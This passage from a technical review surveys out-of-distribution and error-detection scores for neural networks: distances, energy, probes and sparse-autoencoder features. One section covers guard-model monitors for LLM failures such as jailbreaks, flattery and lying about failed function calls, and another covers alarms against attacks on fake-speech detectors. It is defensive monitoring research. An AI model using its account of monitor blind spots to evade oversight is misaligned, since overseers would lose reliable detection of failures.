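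The feature norm ‖h‖ is simpler still, and it detects pure shrinkage directly. Müller and Hein show that in some models, unfamiliar inputs do not generally have shorter representations than familiar ones, contrary to what some researchers have argued. Impulse noise lengthened the representations of the face images described earlier, so a monitor based on the norm should flag values that are too high as well as too low.

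Energy is a useful comparison because it needs only the logits:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Unlike softmax probabilities, the energy score depends on the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 4 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −3, but the first pair has an energy of about −10 and the second about −3. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

The table shows the scores for the cars with equal spread in both directions. A typical red car at (3, 0) would have exactly the values in the last column.

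| Score | Displaced, (3, 8) | Shrunken, (0.2, 0) | Blue car merged at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, in standard deviations | 8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis or nearest neighbour | large | near zero | near zero |
| Residual | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature norm | 8.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Energy | −3.00 | −0.71 | −3.00 |

Energy misses the displaced car for the same reason that confidence does. None of the scores detects merging.

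### Which score works best?

Müller and Hein compared these scores on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, using five collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Score | Average of 44 models | SwinV2-B | A ViT-B trained with strong regularisation | A ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning |
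|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 54.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 47.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9 | 40.0 | 54.3 | 47.0 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 41.6 | 25.7 | 95.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 36.9 | 30.8 | 90.2 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 34.9 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 44.5 |

Normalising improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 models. It made the results slightly worse on the regularised ViT. This fits the explanation, because the lengths of that model's representations already varied about as much as the formula assumes. Even the best average result leaves more than a third of unfamiliar images classed as familiar.

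The best score depends on the network and the kind of shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on classifiers of small images. They grouped the unfamiliar images as near, mid-range or far from the training data, by distance in CLIP's representation space. For VGG-13, an older convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best on near images, while scores that use class prototypes or distances to decision boundaries did better on far ones. For a fine-tuned vision transformer, the best scores were mostly those based on residuals or on how well a few main directions reconstruct the representation.

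Normalising also improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, though the normalised distance was rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet models, however, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested whether someone could choose a score without any unfamiliar examples. They measured how strongly each class in a trained network had collapsed towards a single point, and used this to predict a shortlist of good scores. On a network type left out of the predictor's training data, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice.

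But the shortlists contained about eight scores, and the evaluation rates each shortlist by its best-performing score. An operator would not know which score that is. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the reduction. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

For both kinds of network, scores based on output probabilities were best at finding wrong answers on familiar images. Distances work better on unfamiliar inputs, but a system that used distance instead of confidence would probably catch fewer of its mistakes on familiar ones.

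### Differences the network never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no choice of score can solve the underlying problem, because a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Their network for classifying aeroplanes, cats and trucks therefore placed dogs among the cats, where the Mahalanobis distance barely detected them.

To estimate how much of the detection error is unavoidable, researchers trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so the oracle should do at least as well as any detector that uses the same layer. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.9, they count the 0.1 shortfall from a perfect score as irreducible error. On four ImageNet classifiers, the oracle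 could not cleanly separate the more difficult sets of unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a non-linear oracle might find differences that a linear one misses. The limit also applies only to the last layer before the logits. Earlier layers may still separate images that this layer merges, just as CLIP's patch vectors kept differences that its summary vector lost.

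The second part of the critique is that even when a representation contains the difference, many irrelevant dimensions can hide it. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input in d dimensions has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). An unfamiliar input that is displaced by 5 standard deviations in one direction and ordinary in all others has an expected squared distance 25 higher. With 1,000 dimensions, the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 45, so this increase is hard to notice and the AUROC is about 0.65. With 32 dimensions that include the right one, the AUROC is about 0.95.

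Li, Lu and colleagues measured how much irrelevant dimensions hurt detection by giving the detector information it would not have in practice. They computed the main directions of variation from familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the number of directions that gave the best result. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images the system will receive.

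If losing a small detail, such as the colour of one car, shifts a representation in only a few directions, ordinary variation in the other directions can hide the shift.

### Is an atypical representation a degraded one?

The critique's title says that these detectors answer the wrong questions. They measure whether a representation is atypical, although their stated aim is to detect inputs from a different distribution. But for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, whether the representation is atypical is closer to what matters. A photo from a new camera is out-of-distribution, but if its representation is ordinary, there is little reason for concern.

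This reply is only a partial defense of distance scores. They fail on the dogs among the cats on either question, because the network's representation of a dog lacks the information needed to answer "none of these". A representation can also be far from the reference set while still containing everything the task needs.

An experiment with language models shows how much typicality depends on the reference set. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which are language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery and lying about failed function calls. They then tested whether the guard models could detect these failures, with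 the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the new failures on average. Adding its Mahalanobis distance to its safety score raised this to 44.8%. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%, and tiny for insecure code, from 0% to 1.8%. Across model sizes, the best combination that used a detector on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger used alone. So distance can add information that a classifier's output lacks.

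The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had machine-translated into Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data used to compute the distance, the false-alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. The new examples probably widened the estimated spread in the directions specific to Swahili.

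An operator can therefore remove a whole class of false alarms with a few examples. But those examples only change what the monitor compares the conversations with. If the conversations had been too poorly represented to judge, adding 20 reference examples would still have stopped the alarm without improving the representations. Before adding a new kind of input to the reference set, an operator should check that the model handles it well.

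### Text length

Distance scores for text can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The reference sets contained only ordinary messages, and the scores had to detect a different class, such as spam or jailbreaks. In some datasets, the two classes also differed sharply in length.

Saghir sorted the texts into groups of similar length and drew equal numbers from both classes in each group. The table shows AUROC before and after this matching. The trajectory radius is a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine features that summarise how the activations change across the model's layers. Saghir adapted the other three scores from published ones.

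| Score | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H (dispersion and drift) | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C (distances to reference and other texts) | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV (how distance varies by layer) | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

On texts of similar length, the score that had looked best on all the spam data performed close to chance, while one that had looked useless did well. Matching texts by length left 30% of the spam data in the test of the trajectory radius, so the matched results apply only to lengths that both classes share.

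Text length can affect a distance score because many methods average a text's token vectors before measuring distance, and an average over more tokens varies less. If token vectors scatter independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average of 10 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.32. Short texts therefore tend to look unusual when the reference set consists of long texts. Real tokens are not independent, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

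This confound is a serious problem when looking for degradation in long documents. Accuracy falls with length, as the padding experiments showed, so a score that only measures length would appear to predict errors. Comparing the score with a token count, or matching for length as Saghir did, would reveal this.

### Rankings that run backward

After controlling for length, the trajectory radius had an AUROC of 0.444 on new hate-speech data, so it tended to rank hateful messages as more typical than harmless ones. The nine features did contain useful information, since a linear classifier that Saghir trained on them with labels reached 0.644. The same happened with toxic chats, where the radius scored 0.457 and the classifier 0.656.

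The obvious guess is that the unfamiliar group was closer to the reference set, but its centre was actually farther away. What brought the scores down was that its members were more tightly clustered. For a group G with centre ν_G and covariance C_G, each deviation from the reference mean μ splits into two parts:

z − μ = (ν_G − μ) + (z − ν_G)

After squaring, the cross term averages to zero, because deviations from a group's own centre cancel out. With P as the inverse covariance of the reference set, apart from a small stabilising constant, the mean squared distance is

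E_G[(z − μ)ᵀP(z − μ)] = (ν_G − μ)ᵀP(ν_G − μ) + tr(P C_G)

The first term is the distance of the group's centre, and the second is its spread.

For example, suppose that in one dimension familiar inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean squared distance from 0 is 1 for the familiar inputs and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the unfamiliar ones. Ranking by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.41, while ranking by the value itself gives 0.67.

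Saghir's results on new data from the four original tasks follow the same arithmetic. The middle columns show how much larger each term was for the unfamiliar class than for the familiar one.

| Task | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
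| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

To test whether spread causes the rankings, Saghir moved the unfamiliar points towards or away from their own centre until both classes had equal spread. AUROC rose to 0.545 for hate speech and 0.572 for toxic chats. It fell to 0.636 for spam, where the unfamiliar class had been more spread out than the familiar one. The result explains the reversals, but the adjustment can't be used to fix a monitor in deployment because it requires knowing which inputs are unfamiliar.

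Reversing the score has a similar drawback, since knowing when to reverse it requires labelled examples. The gain would also be small. With the direction chosen on separate labelled data, the AUROC for toxic chats was still only 0.543.

Backward rankings also appeared on online comments (AUROC 0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435). But of ten other evaluations, five had an AUROC clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. The class labels also don't measure how well the model represented the texts. A toxic message may have a sound representation, so these experiments test whether distance detects an unfamiliar category, which is a weaker claim than that it detects degradation.

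*NLP-ADBench* (2024) compared 19 methods for detecting outliers in text on eight datasets, and none was best on all of them. Standard outlier detectors applied to transformer embeddings did better than methods designed specifically for text.

### Averaging over tokens

Averaging over tokens can hide the ones that matter. If one of 500 tokens is displaced by 20 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.04 standard deviations. If the tokens are independent, this shift is less than one standard deviation of the average itself. The monitors for driving systems had the same problem with a pedestrian who covers four cells of a large map.

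Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give an example in which averaging a text's token representations removes the anomaly, however large it is. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

Their method replaces the plain average with attention pooling. For a text whose token vectors form the columns of a matrix Z, a learned vector w determines how much each token counts:

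z̄ = Z · softmax(β Zᵀw)

The method then squares the difference between wᵀz̄ and the same quantity computed over all the reference tokens, and sums these squares over several vectors w. If β is 0, every token counts equally, and with enough vectors the sum is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In the example, w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a familiar text, the token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, so wᵀz̄ is 1.93, the same as for the reference tokens. In an unfamiliar text, both tokens get equal weight and wᵀz̄ is 0. The squared difference from the reference value is therefore 3.7 for the unfamiliar text and 0 for the familiar one.

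Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, an older summarisation model trained on BBC news articles. The unfamiliar texts were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat conversations. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, attention pooling also accepted 4.7% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance between plain averages and 27.8% for the best competing method. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which resemble BBC articles most closely, attention pooling accepted 13% and the Mahalanobis distance 92%.

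Unfamiliarity and failure can coincide here. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that such a model often summarises CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". But the test measures only whether the detector recognises the source, and news articles and chats probably differ in length as well as content. The method had a small advantage in English-to-French translation, where it accepted 70.4% of unfamiliar texts and the best alternative accepted 77.1%.

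Another way to preserve rare signals is to count them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a score that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The score is the number of active features that never occurred in a trusted reference set, so each new feature raises it by one, however ordinary the rest of the vector is.

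### Distance from correct answers

All the reference sets so far consist of familiar inputs, including ones the model got wrong. *REMA* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses only inputs the model answered correctly. This comes closer to measuring degradation, because it compares a representation with ones that were good enough for the task.

For each answer, researchers in one study took the last token's vector at each generation step and averaged these vectors separately for each layer. The deviation of a wrong answer is its average distance to the k nearest correct answers. As a baseline, they computed the same distance for each correct answer, excluding the answer itself from its neighbors. They did this for five open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, on tasks ranging from school mathematics to questions about images.

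Wrong answers were farther from the correct ones in every combination of model and task. On average, their distance was 21 to 41% larger than the baseline for text tasks and 25 to 73% larger for tasks with images.

These are differences between averages, so they do not show how well the distance would identify individual wrong answers. Suppose correct answers have an average distance of 1 and wrong ones 1.27, a difference found in one model on difficult science questions. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC would be only about 0.65.

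The labels may also be unreliable, because Li, Deng and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its text exactly matches the reference answer, apart from capitals and surrounding spaces. Under this rule, Qwen3 4B solved 22% of the school mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter Llama solved 10%, whereas an 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 86% of such problems in the padding experiments. Many of the answers REMA labels wrong may therefore be right answers with extra words around them, in which case part of the measured distance reflects format or length. The result for image tasks is more convincing because accuracy was above 70% on several and the differences were mostly larger.

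REMA also tries to find the layer at which an error begins, by picking the first layer where a wrong answer's distance exceeds the baseline average by two standard deviations. If the distances for correct answers were normally distributed, about 2.3% of correct answers would exceed that threshold at any one layer, and 56% would exceed it at least once over 36 independent layers. Neighbouring layers are closely related, so the true share is probably much lower, but a "divergence point" means little unless we know how often correct answers have one too.

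An operator could use the same distance at run time to compare each new answer with answers that people have checked. This would still miss merged representations, such as the blue car at (3, 0).

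## What hidden activations add to output confidence

A monitor that reads a model's activations is worth building only if it catches errors that output confidence misses, because confidence is already available with the output. The monitor's AUROC alone doesn't show whether it does, since a monitor can have a good AUROC and still flag the same answers that low confidence would have flagged.

Hidden activations and output confidence probably carry some of the same information, because the model computes its confidence from those activations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear regression on hidden states recovered a substantial part of the log-probability a model gives to a text. Adding that log-probability as an input to a grammaticality probe did not consistently improve the probe.

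### Removing confidence from a probe's score

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests for this overlap. The test starts with the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is the negative log-probability the model gave to that token. A linear regression predicts this loss from the model's confidence (its highest next-token probability) and the length of the activation vector. Tokens with a higher loss than predicted are labeled 1, and the others 0. A linear probe on a middle layer of the frozen model then learns to predict the label.

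A probe trained this way can still pick up confidence, so Carmichael also removes it from the evaluation. After converting all the quantities to ranks, one subtracts from both the probe's scores and the losses whatever a regression on confidence and vector length can explain. The correlation between the remainders is the partial correlation. With a single control z, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

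Suppose a probe's scores correlate at 0.5 with the loss and −0.6 with confidence, and the loss correlates at −0.7 with confidence. The numerator of the partial correlation between the scores and the loss, controlling for confidence, is 0.5 − (−0.6)(−0.7) = 0.08. The partial correlation is 0.14, so confidence accounts for most of the probe's apparent ability to predict the loss.

In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, controlling for confidence and vector length reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Nearly all of the drop came from confidence, and vector length made no difference. Across 14 models from six families, the two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 44 to 76%). Carmichael calls the remaining correlation observability.

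The highest probability is a crude summary of the output. Suppose a model gives its top word a probability of 0.5 in two sentences, and the top word is wrong in both. In the first, one other word has the remaining 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. In the second, 500 other words have a probability of 0.001 each, so the loss is 6.9. A probe that detects this difference predicts the loss better than the highest probability does, even though the full output probabilities already show the difference.

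Entropy captures this spread. When Carmichael added output entropy as a third control, GPT-2's partial correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211. Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 0.240 to 0.103, compared with a raw correlation of 0.650. A monitor for Qwen would therefore have to outperform entropy as well as confidence to be very useful.

A stricter control uses the last layer, which determines every output probability. Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations, then controlled for its prediction as well as confidence and vector length. GPT-2's partial correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.140, so the middle layer seems to contain some information that the predictor did not extract from the last one. A larger predictor made no difference in a test on Qwen 2.5 7B. But the predictor may have missed information that the logits contain, such as entropy, which this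 measure does not control for separately.

### Models that lose the signal

The Pythia models are useful to compare because their developers trained every size on the same data with nearly the same method. The last two columns show the partial correlation, first with the basic controls and then with the final-layer predictor added.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Confidence and length removed | Final-layer predictor also removed |
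|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The two models with 24 layers and 16 heads have much lower values than the rest. A second version of the 1.4B model, trained on deduplicated data, scored 0.100. Probing other layers or using non-linear probes did not raise these models' values to the level of the others.

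The 1.4B model had the signal early in training, but its partial correlation fell from 0.314 after about 2 billion tokens to 0.106 at the end, after 300 billion, while the model became far better at predicting text. The 1B model's partial correlation dipped to 0.134 partway through training and recovered to 0.246. Carmichael concludes that training can erase the signal in some configurations and preserve it in others.

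The word "erase" is a little strong, because the measurements fluctuate. After 134 billion tokens, the 1.4B model was back at 0.214, above Carmichael's threshold of 0.21 for a healthy model, and then it fell again. Whether a model counts as healthy may depend partly on when its developers stopped training it.

It is also unclear whether architecture is the cause. The number of layers and the number of heads change together in Pythia, so comparing models within the suite cannot separate their effects. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers, number of heads and vector size, yet their partial correlations are 0.093 and 0.313. Carmichael accepts that the training method also matters. For an operator, a probe's good result on one model is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform on another.

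### One error in eight

Carmichael then applied the probes to question answering without training them on any questions. The test used three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters and three question sets, covering reading comprehension, medicine and common misconceptions. For each answer, Carmichael averaged the probe's score and the model's confidence over the tokens. Each monitor then flagged the 20% of answers it scored worst.

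In seven of the nine combinations, the probe flagged 10.9 to 13.4% of the model's errors that confidence had not flagged. In the other two, both for Phi-3 Mini, it flagged 6.6% and 4.1%. Carmichael says the probe catches about one in eight confident errors, but the percentages in the tables are shares of all errors, and "confident" includes any answer outside the 20% with the lowest confidence.

Flagging 20% of answers creates a lot of review work. Qwen 2.5 7B got about 400 of 1,000 medical questions wrong. Confidence and the probe each flag 200 answers, so a person who checks both lists reads up to 400 answers. The probe adds about 54 errors to those caught by confidence, or 13.4% of the model's errors.

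A monitor that flagged answers at random might do just as well. It would catch a fifth of the errors that low-confidence flagging missed. If two thirds of the 200 answers flagged for low confidence were wrong, that method would miss about 267 errors, and random flags would catch 53 of them.

Carmichael calculated this baseline only for GPT-2's next-token predictions, counting a token as an error if its loss was above the median. At a 20% flag rate, the probe exclusively caught 14.9% of the errors, while random flags would have caught 13.0%. At 10%, the figures were 10.8% and 8.1%. On the question sets, confidence alone was more precise than the probe at every flag rate, so extra checks might be better used on the answers with the next-lowest confidence.

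The probes did worse on the errors closest to silent degradation. Among wrong, highly confident answers to the misconception questions, their AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 on the three models. A model that repeats a popular myth may represent the question well, so not all of these errors involve degraded representations. But output confidence doesn't help detect them, and the probes hardly detected them either.

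Loss per token is also an imprecise measure of failure. No reader could predict the name of the city after "She moved to", so a high loss there does not mean that the model has failed. The GPT-2 probe had a partial correlation of 0.539 on Python code, higher than on the Wikipedia text it was trained on. Carmichael suggests that the probe detects how predictable a text's structure is, for example where a bracket has to close. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters and is from an older generation, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

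### Comparisons with stronger baselines

Another way to test a monitor is to combine everything available without activations, then measure how much activations add. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a baseline detector on the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the score of a probe on the hidden states as an input. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors.

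| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a hacking technique or a software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that does not exist. The hidden states predicted these errors well on their own but added almost nothing to output confidence. The same numbers appeared in the training and test data, so a detector could learn which ones were real. For Qwen, a detector that used only the number reached an AUROC of 0.983.

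The gain on multiple-choice questions is larger, but it depends on the quality of the baseline. It fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues also gave the baseline the explanation that Llama usually includes with its choice. The gain grew when they removed the token probabilities and the agreement between answers, even though the combined detector got worse, so a large gain can be a sign of a weak baseline.

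In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), the task was to predict which families of physics problems would expose a language model's reliance on shortcuts. Adding hidden states to a combined baseline raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but entropy alone, fitted to labelled examples, also beat that baseline, at 0.727. The probe scored 0.033 higher than entropy, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so 135 families were too few to show which was better.

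A probe is fitted to labelled examples of right and wrong answers, while raw confidence is not. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares the two before and after Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to convert a score into a probability. Before scaling, the probes matched or beat the confidence signals. Afterwards, the confidence signals generally had lower calibration error, though a linear probe still had the best Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome).

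A probe can also score well by detecting only simpler properties that correlate with errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of a model's reasoning, the form of its answer and the difficulty of the problem all help predict whether the answer is right.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states help predict correctness after controlling for length, confidence and difficulty. Early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, they added little when the test covered many questions. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is identical. Such a signal is more useful for choosing between two attempts at a question than for deciding which questions to send to a person.

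### Counting unfamiliar concepts

A probe needs labelled examples of the property it is meant to detect. Sparse autoencoders, mentioned in the previous section, learn from unlabelled activations instead. For an activation vector x, they compute

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the columns of D are the directions those features stand for. Training minimises

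‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

so the reconstruction x̂ has to be accurate while most features stay at zero. Researchers often call the features concepts, because many respond to something a person can name.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, use these features to measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model. They expect an unusual input to activate more features, to activate rare ones, or to be hard to reconstruct. Their energy score combines these signs:

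F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ_i z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature that is active on half the examples adds nothing, while one that is active on one in a thousand adds 6.9 times its strength. This score is unrelated to the energy computed from logits in the previous section.

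In the car classifier, the score detects the displaced car but misses the shrunken and merged ones. Suppose the dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each active on half of the familiar cars, and s is 1. The dictionary reconstructs the displaced car at (3, 8) as (3, 0), so its score is 64. If the dictionary also had a rare feature for (0, 1), active on one in a thousand cars, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the feature would add 8 × 6.9 = 55 to the score. The shrunken car at (0.2, 0) and the blue car merged at (3, 0) both score zero, like a typical red car.

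Suresh and colleagues first tested the idea on a small GPT-2 model trained on simple, typo-free children's stories. The model read single characters, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. Text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in the sixth layer than clean text did.

The energy score detected these texts better than the alternatives. When 20% of the words had a typo, its AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy. At 80%, the figures were 0.999, 0.982 and 0.784. Internal measures add information beyond output uncertainty here, but the task was to detect typos rather than wrong answers.

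They then added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Llama's 15.7-point drop is surprisingly large, since the same model lost at most 9.4 points to typos and word changes in Brittlebench. It lost 7.4 points on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models have seen in training, even with typos in 75% of the words. Part of the 15.7-point drop may therefore come from changing the wording of questions that Llama had memorised.

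As accuracy fell, the number of active features rose, by up to about 10% on the version without memorised questions. These figures are averages for each level of typos, so they don't show that the extra features identify the questions Llama gets wrong. Typos also give Llama more tokens to process, which may explain some of the rise, because more tokens can activate more distinct features.

The paper also proposes two remedies, the first of which is to train on the examples with the highest energy scores. Suresh and colleagues sorted texts with typos into ten equal groups by score and fine-tuned the small model on each group separately. Groups above the 70th percentile gave a final loss about 3% lower than the lowest group, and the top group reached the lowest group's loss in two thirds of the training steps. The improvement over an average group was only about 1%, and this is a fairer comparison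 because an average group is closer to a random choice of examples. They describe the gains for Llama as fairly minimal.

The second remedy changes the representations directly. The researchers added small matrices to Llama's attention layers and trained them to move the features of noisy passages towards the average features of clean ones. The noisy passages came from Spoken-SQuAD, whose reading-comprehension passages contain speech-recognition errors such as misheard words. The share of exactly correct answers on these passages rose from 49.5% to 58.3%.

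The experiment gives little evidence that fine-tuning restored information the noise had degraded. The same fine-tuning also raised the result on clean passages from 60.0% to 67.9%, and the gap between clean and noisy passages shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something that helps with both, perhaps a better match to the expected answer format.

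Sparse autoencoders may also discard part of the signal that a monitor needs, because training rewards them for reconstructing the directions in which activations vary most. Carmichael's probe in GPT-2 used a direction in which activations vary little. A probe on 24,576 autoencoder features had a partial correlation of 0.255, compared with 0.288 for a probe on the 768 original activations.

### An audit of two audio detectors

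A 2026 audit of two systems for detecting fake speech provides some of the strongest evidence against internal monitors. Both systems reduce a clip of about four seconds to 160 numbers, which a linear layer uses to classify the voice as genuine or fake. The first, AASIST, has about 298,000 parameters. The second, SSL-AASIST, feeds the output of a pretrained speech encoder with about 300 million parameters into almost the same final stages.

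On ordinary clips from the collection AASIST was trained for, confidence predicted the model's errors better than its activations did, contrary to what the auditor expected. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.954, while the best internal monitor reached 0.659. The internal monitors were Mahalanobis distances at 12 points in the network and were not trained on examples of errors, so a trained probe might have done better. Still, the result agrees with what Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found for familiar images.

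An earlier version of the analysis reached the opposite conclusion because it tested confidence only on successful attacks, which were clips the auditor had altered until the detector confidently gave the wrong verdict. Selecting errors for high confidence makes confidence look useless for detecting them. The same problem can affect any study of silent degradation that compares monitors only on high-confidence failures.

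Confidence did fail to predict errors when the auditor moved AASIST to a newer collection of recordings. Of the 766 errors, 702 were genuine voices that the system had called fake. Among genuine voices alone, confidence had an AUROC of 0.339 for predicting errors, so AASIST tended to be more confident when it wrongly rejected a genuine voice than when it correctly accepted one. A rule that referred only low-confidence clips to a person would have missed almost all of these errors. The overall AUROC was higher, at 0.656, but when nearly all the errors are in one class, a score can predict them just by telling the classes apart.

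Activations were more useful for finding out what had gone wrong. The auditor trained a new linear probe on the 160 numbers, using labelled clips from the newer collection. For SSL-AASIST, the probe separated genuine from fake voices with an AUROC of 0.996, so the representation was sound. The detector's decision threshold was in the wrong place, and moving it cut the error rate from 28.7% to 4.2%. For AASIST, the probe reached only 0.859, down from 1.000 on the original collection. Moving the threshold cut its error rate from 37.4% to 28.9%, and retraining the last layer cut it to 23.0%. The remaining errors probably reflect a degraded representation.

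Both systems rejected most genuine voices, so their outputs looked similar. Output confidence could not have shown that one needed a new threshold and the other retraining. But this diagnosis describes a whole collection of clips and requires labels from it, so it cannot replace a monitor that scores each clip.

The audit also tested distance scores as alarms for deliberate attacks. On AASIST's 160 numbers, the distance separated attacked clips from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.987. The AUROC fell to 0.851 when attacked clips were compared with clips that had harmless changes, such as compression or added noise. A threshold chosen on untouched clips raised false alarms on 73% of the harmlessly altered ones. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the monitor caught about 61% of attacks. An operator should therefore set the threshold on inputs processed the same way as those the system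 will receive.

### Where internal signals help

Activations seem to add most when they are used to detect something specific that confidence doesn't measure. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models two- to four-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe on the activations distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Signals computed from output probabilities, such as entropy, did not exceed 0.70.

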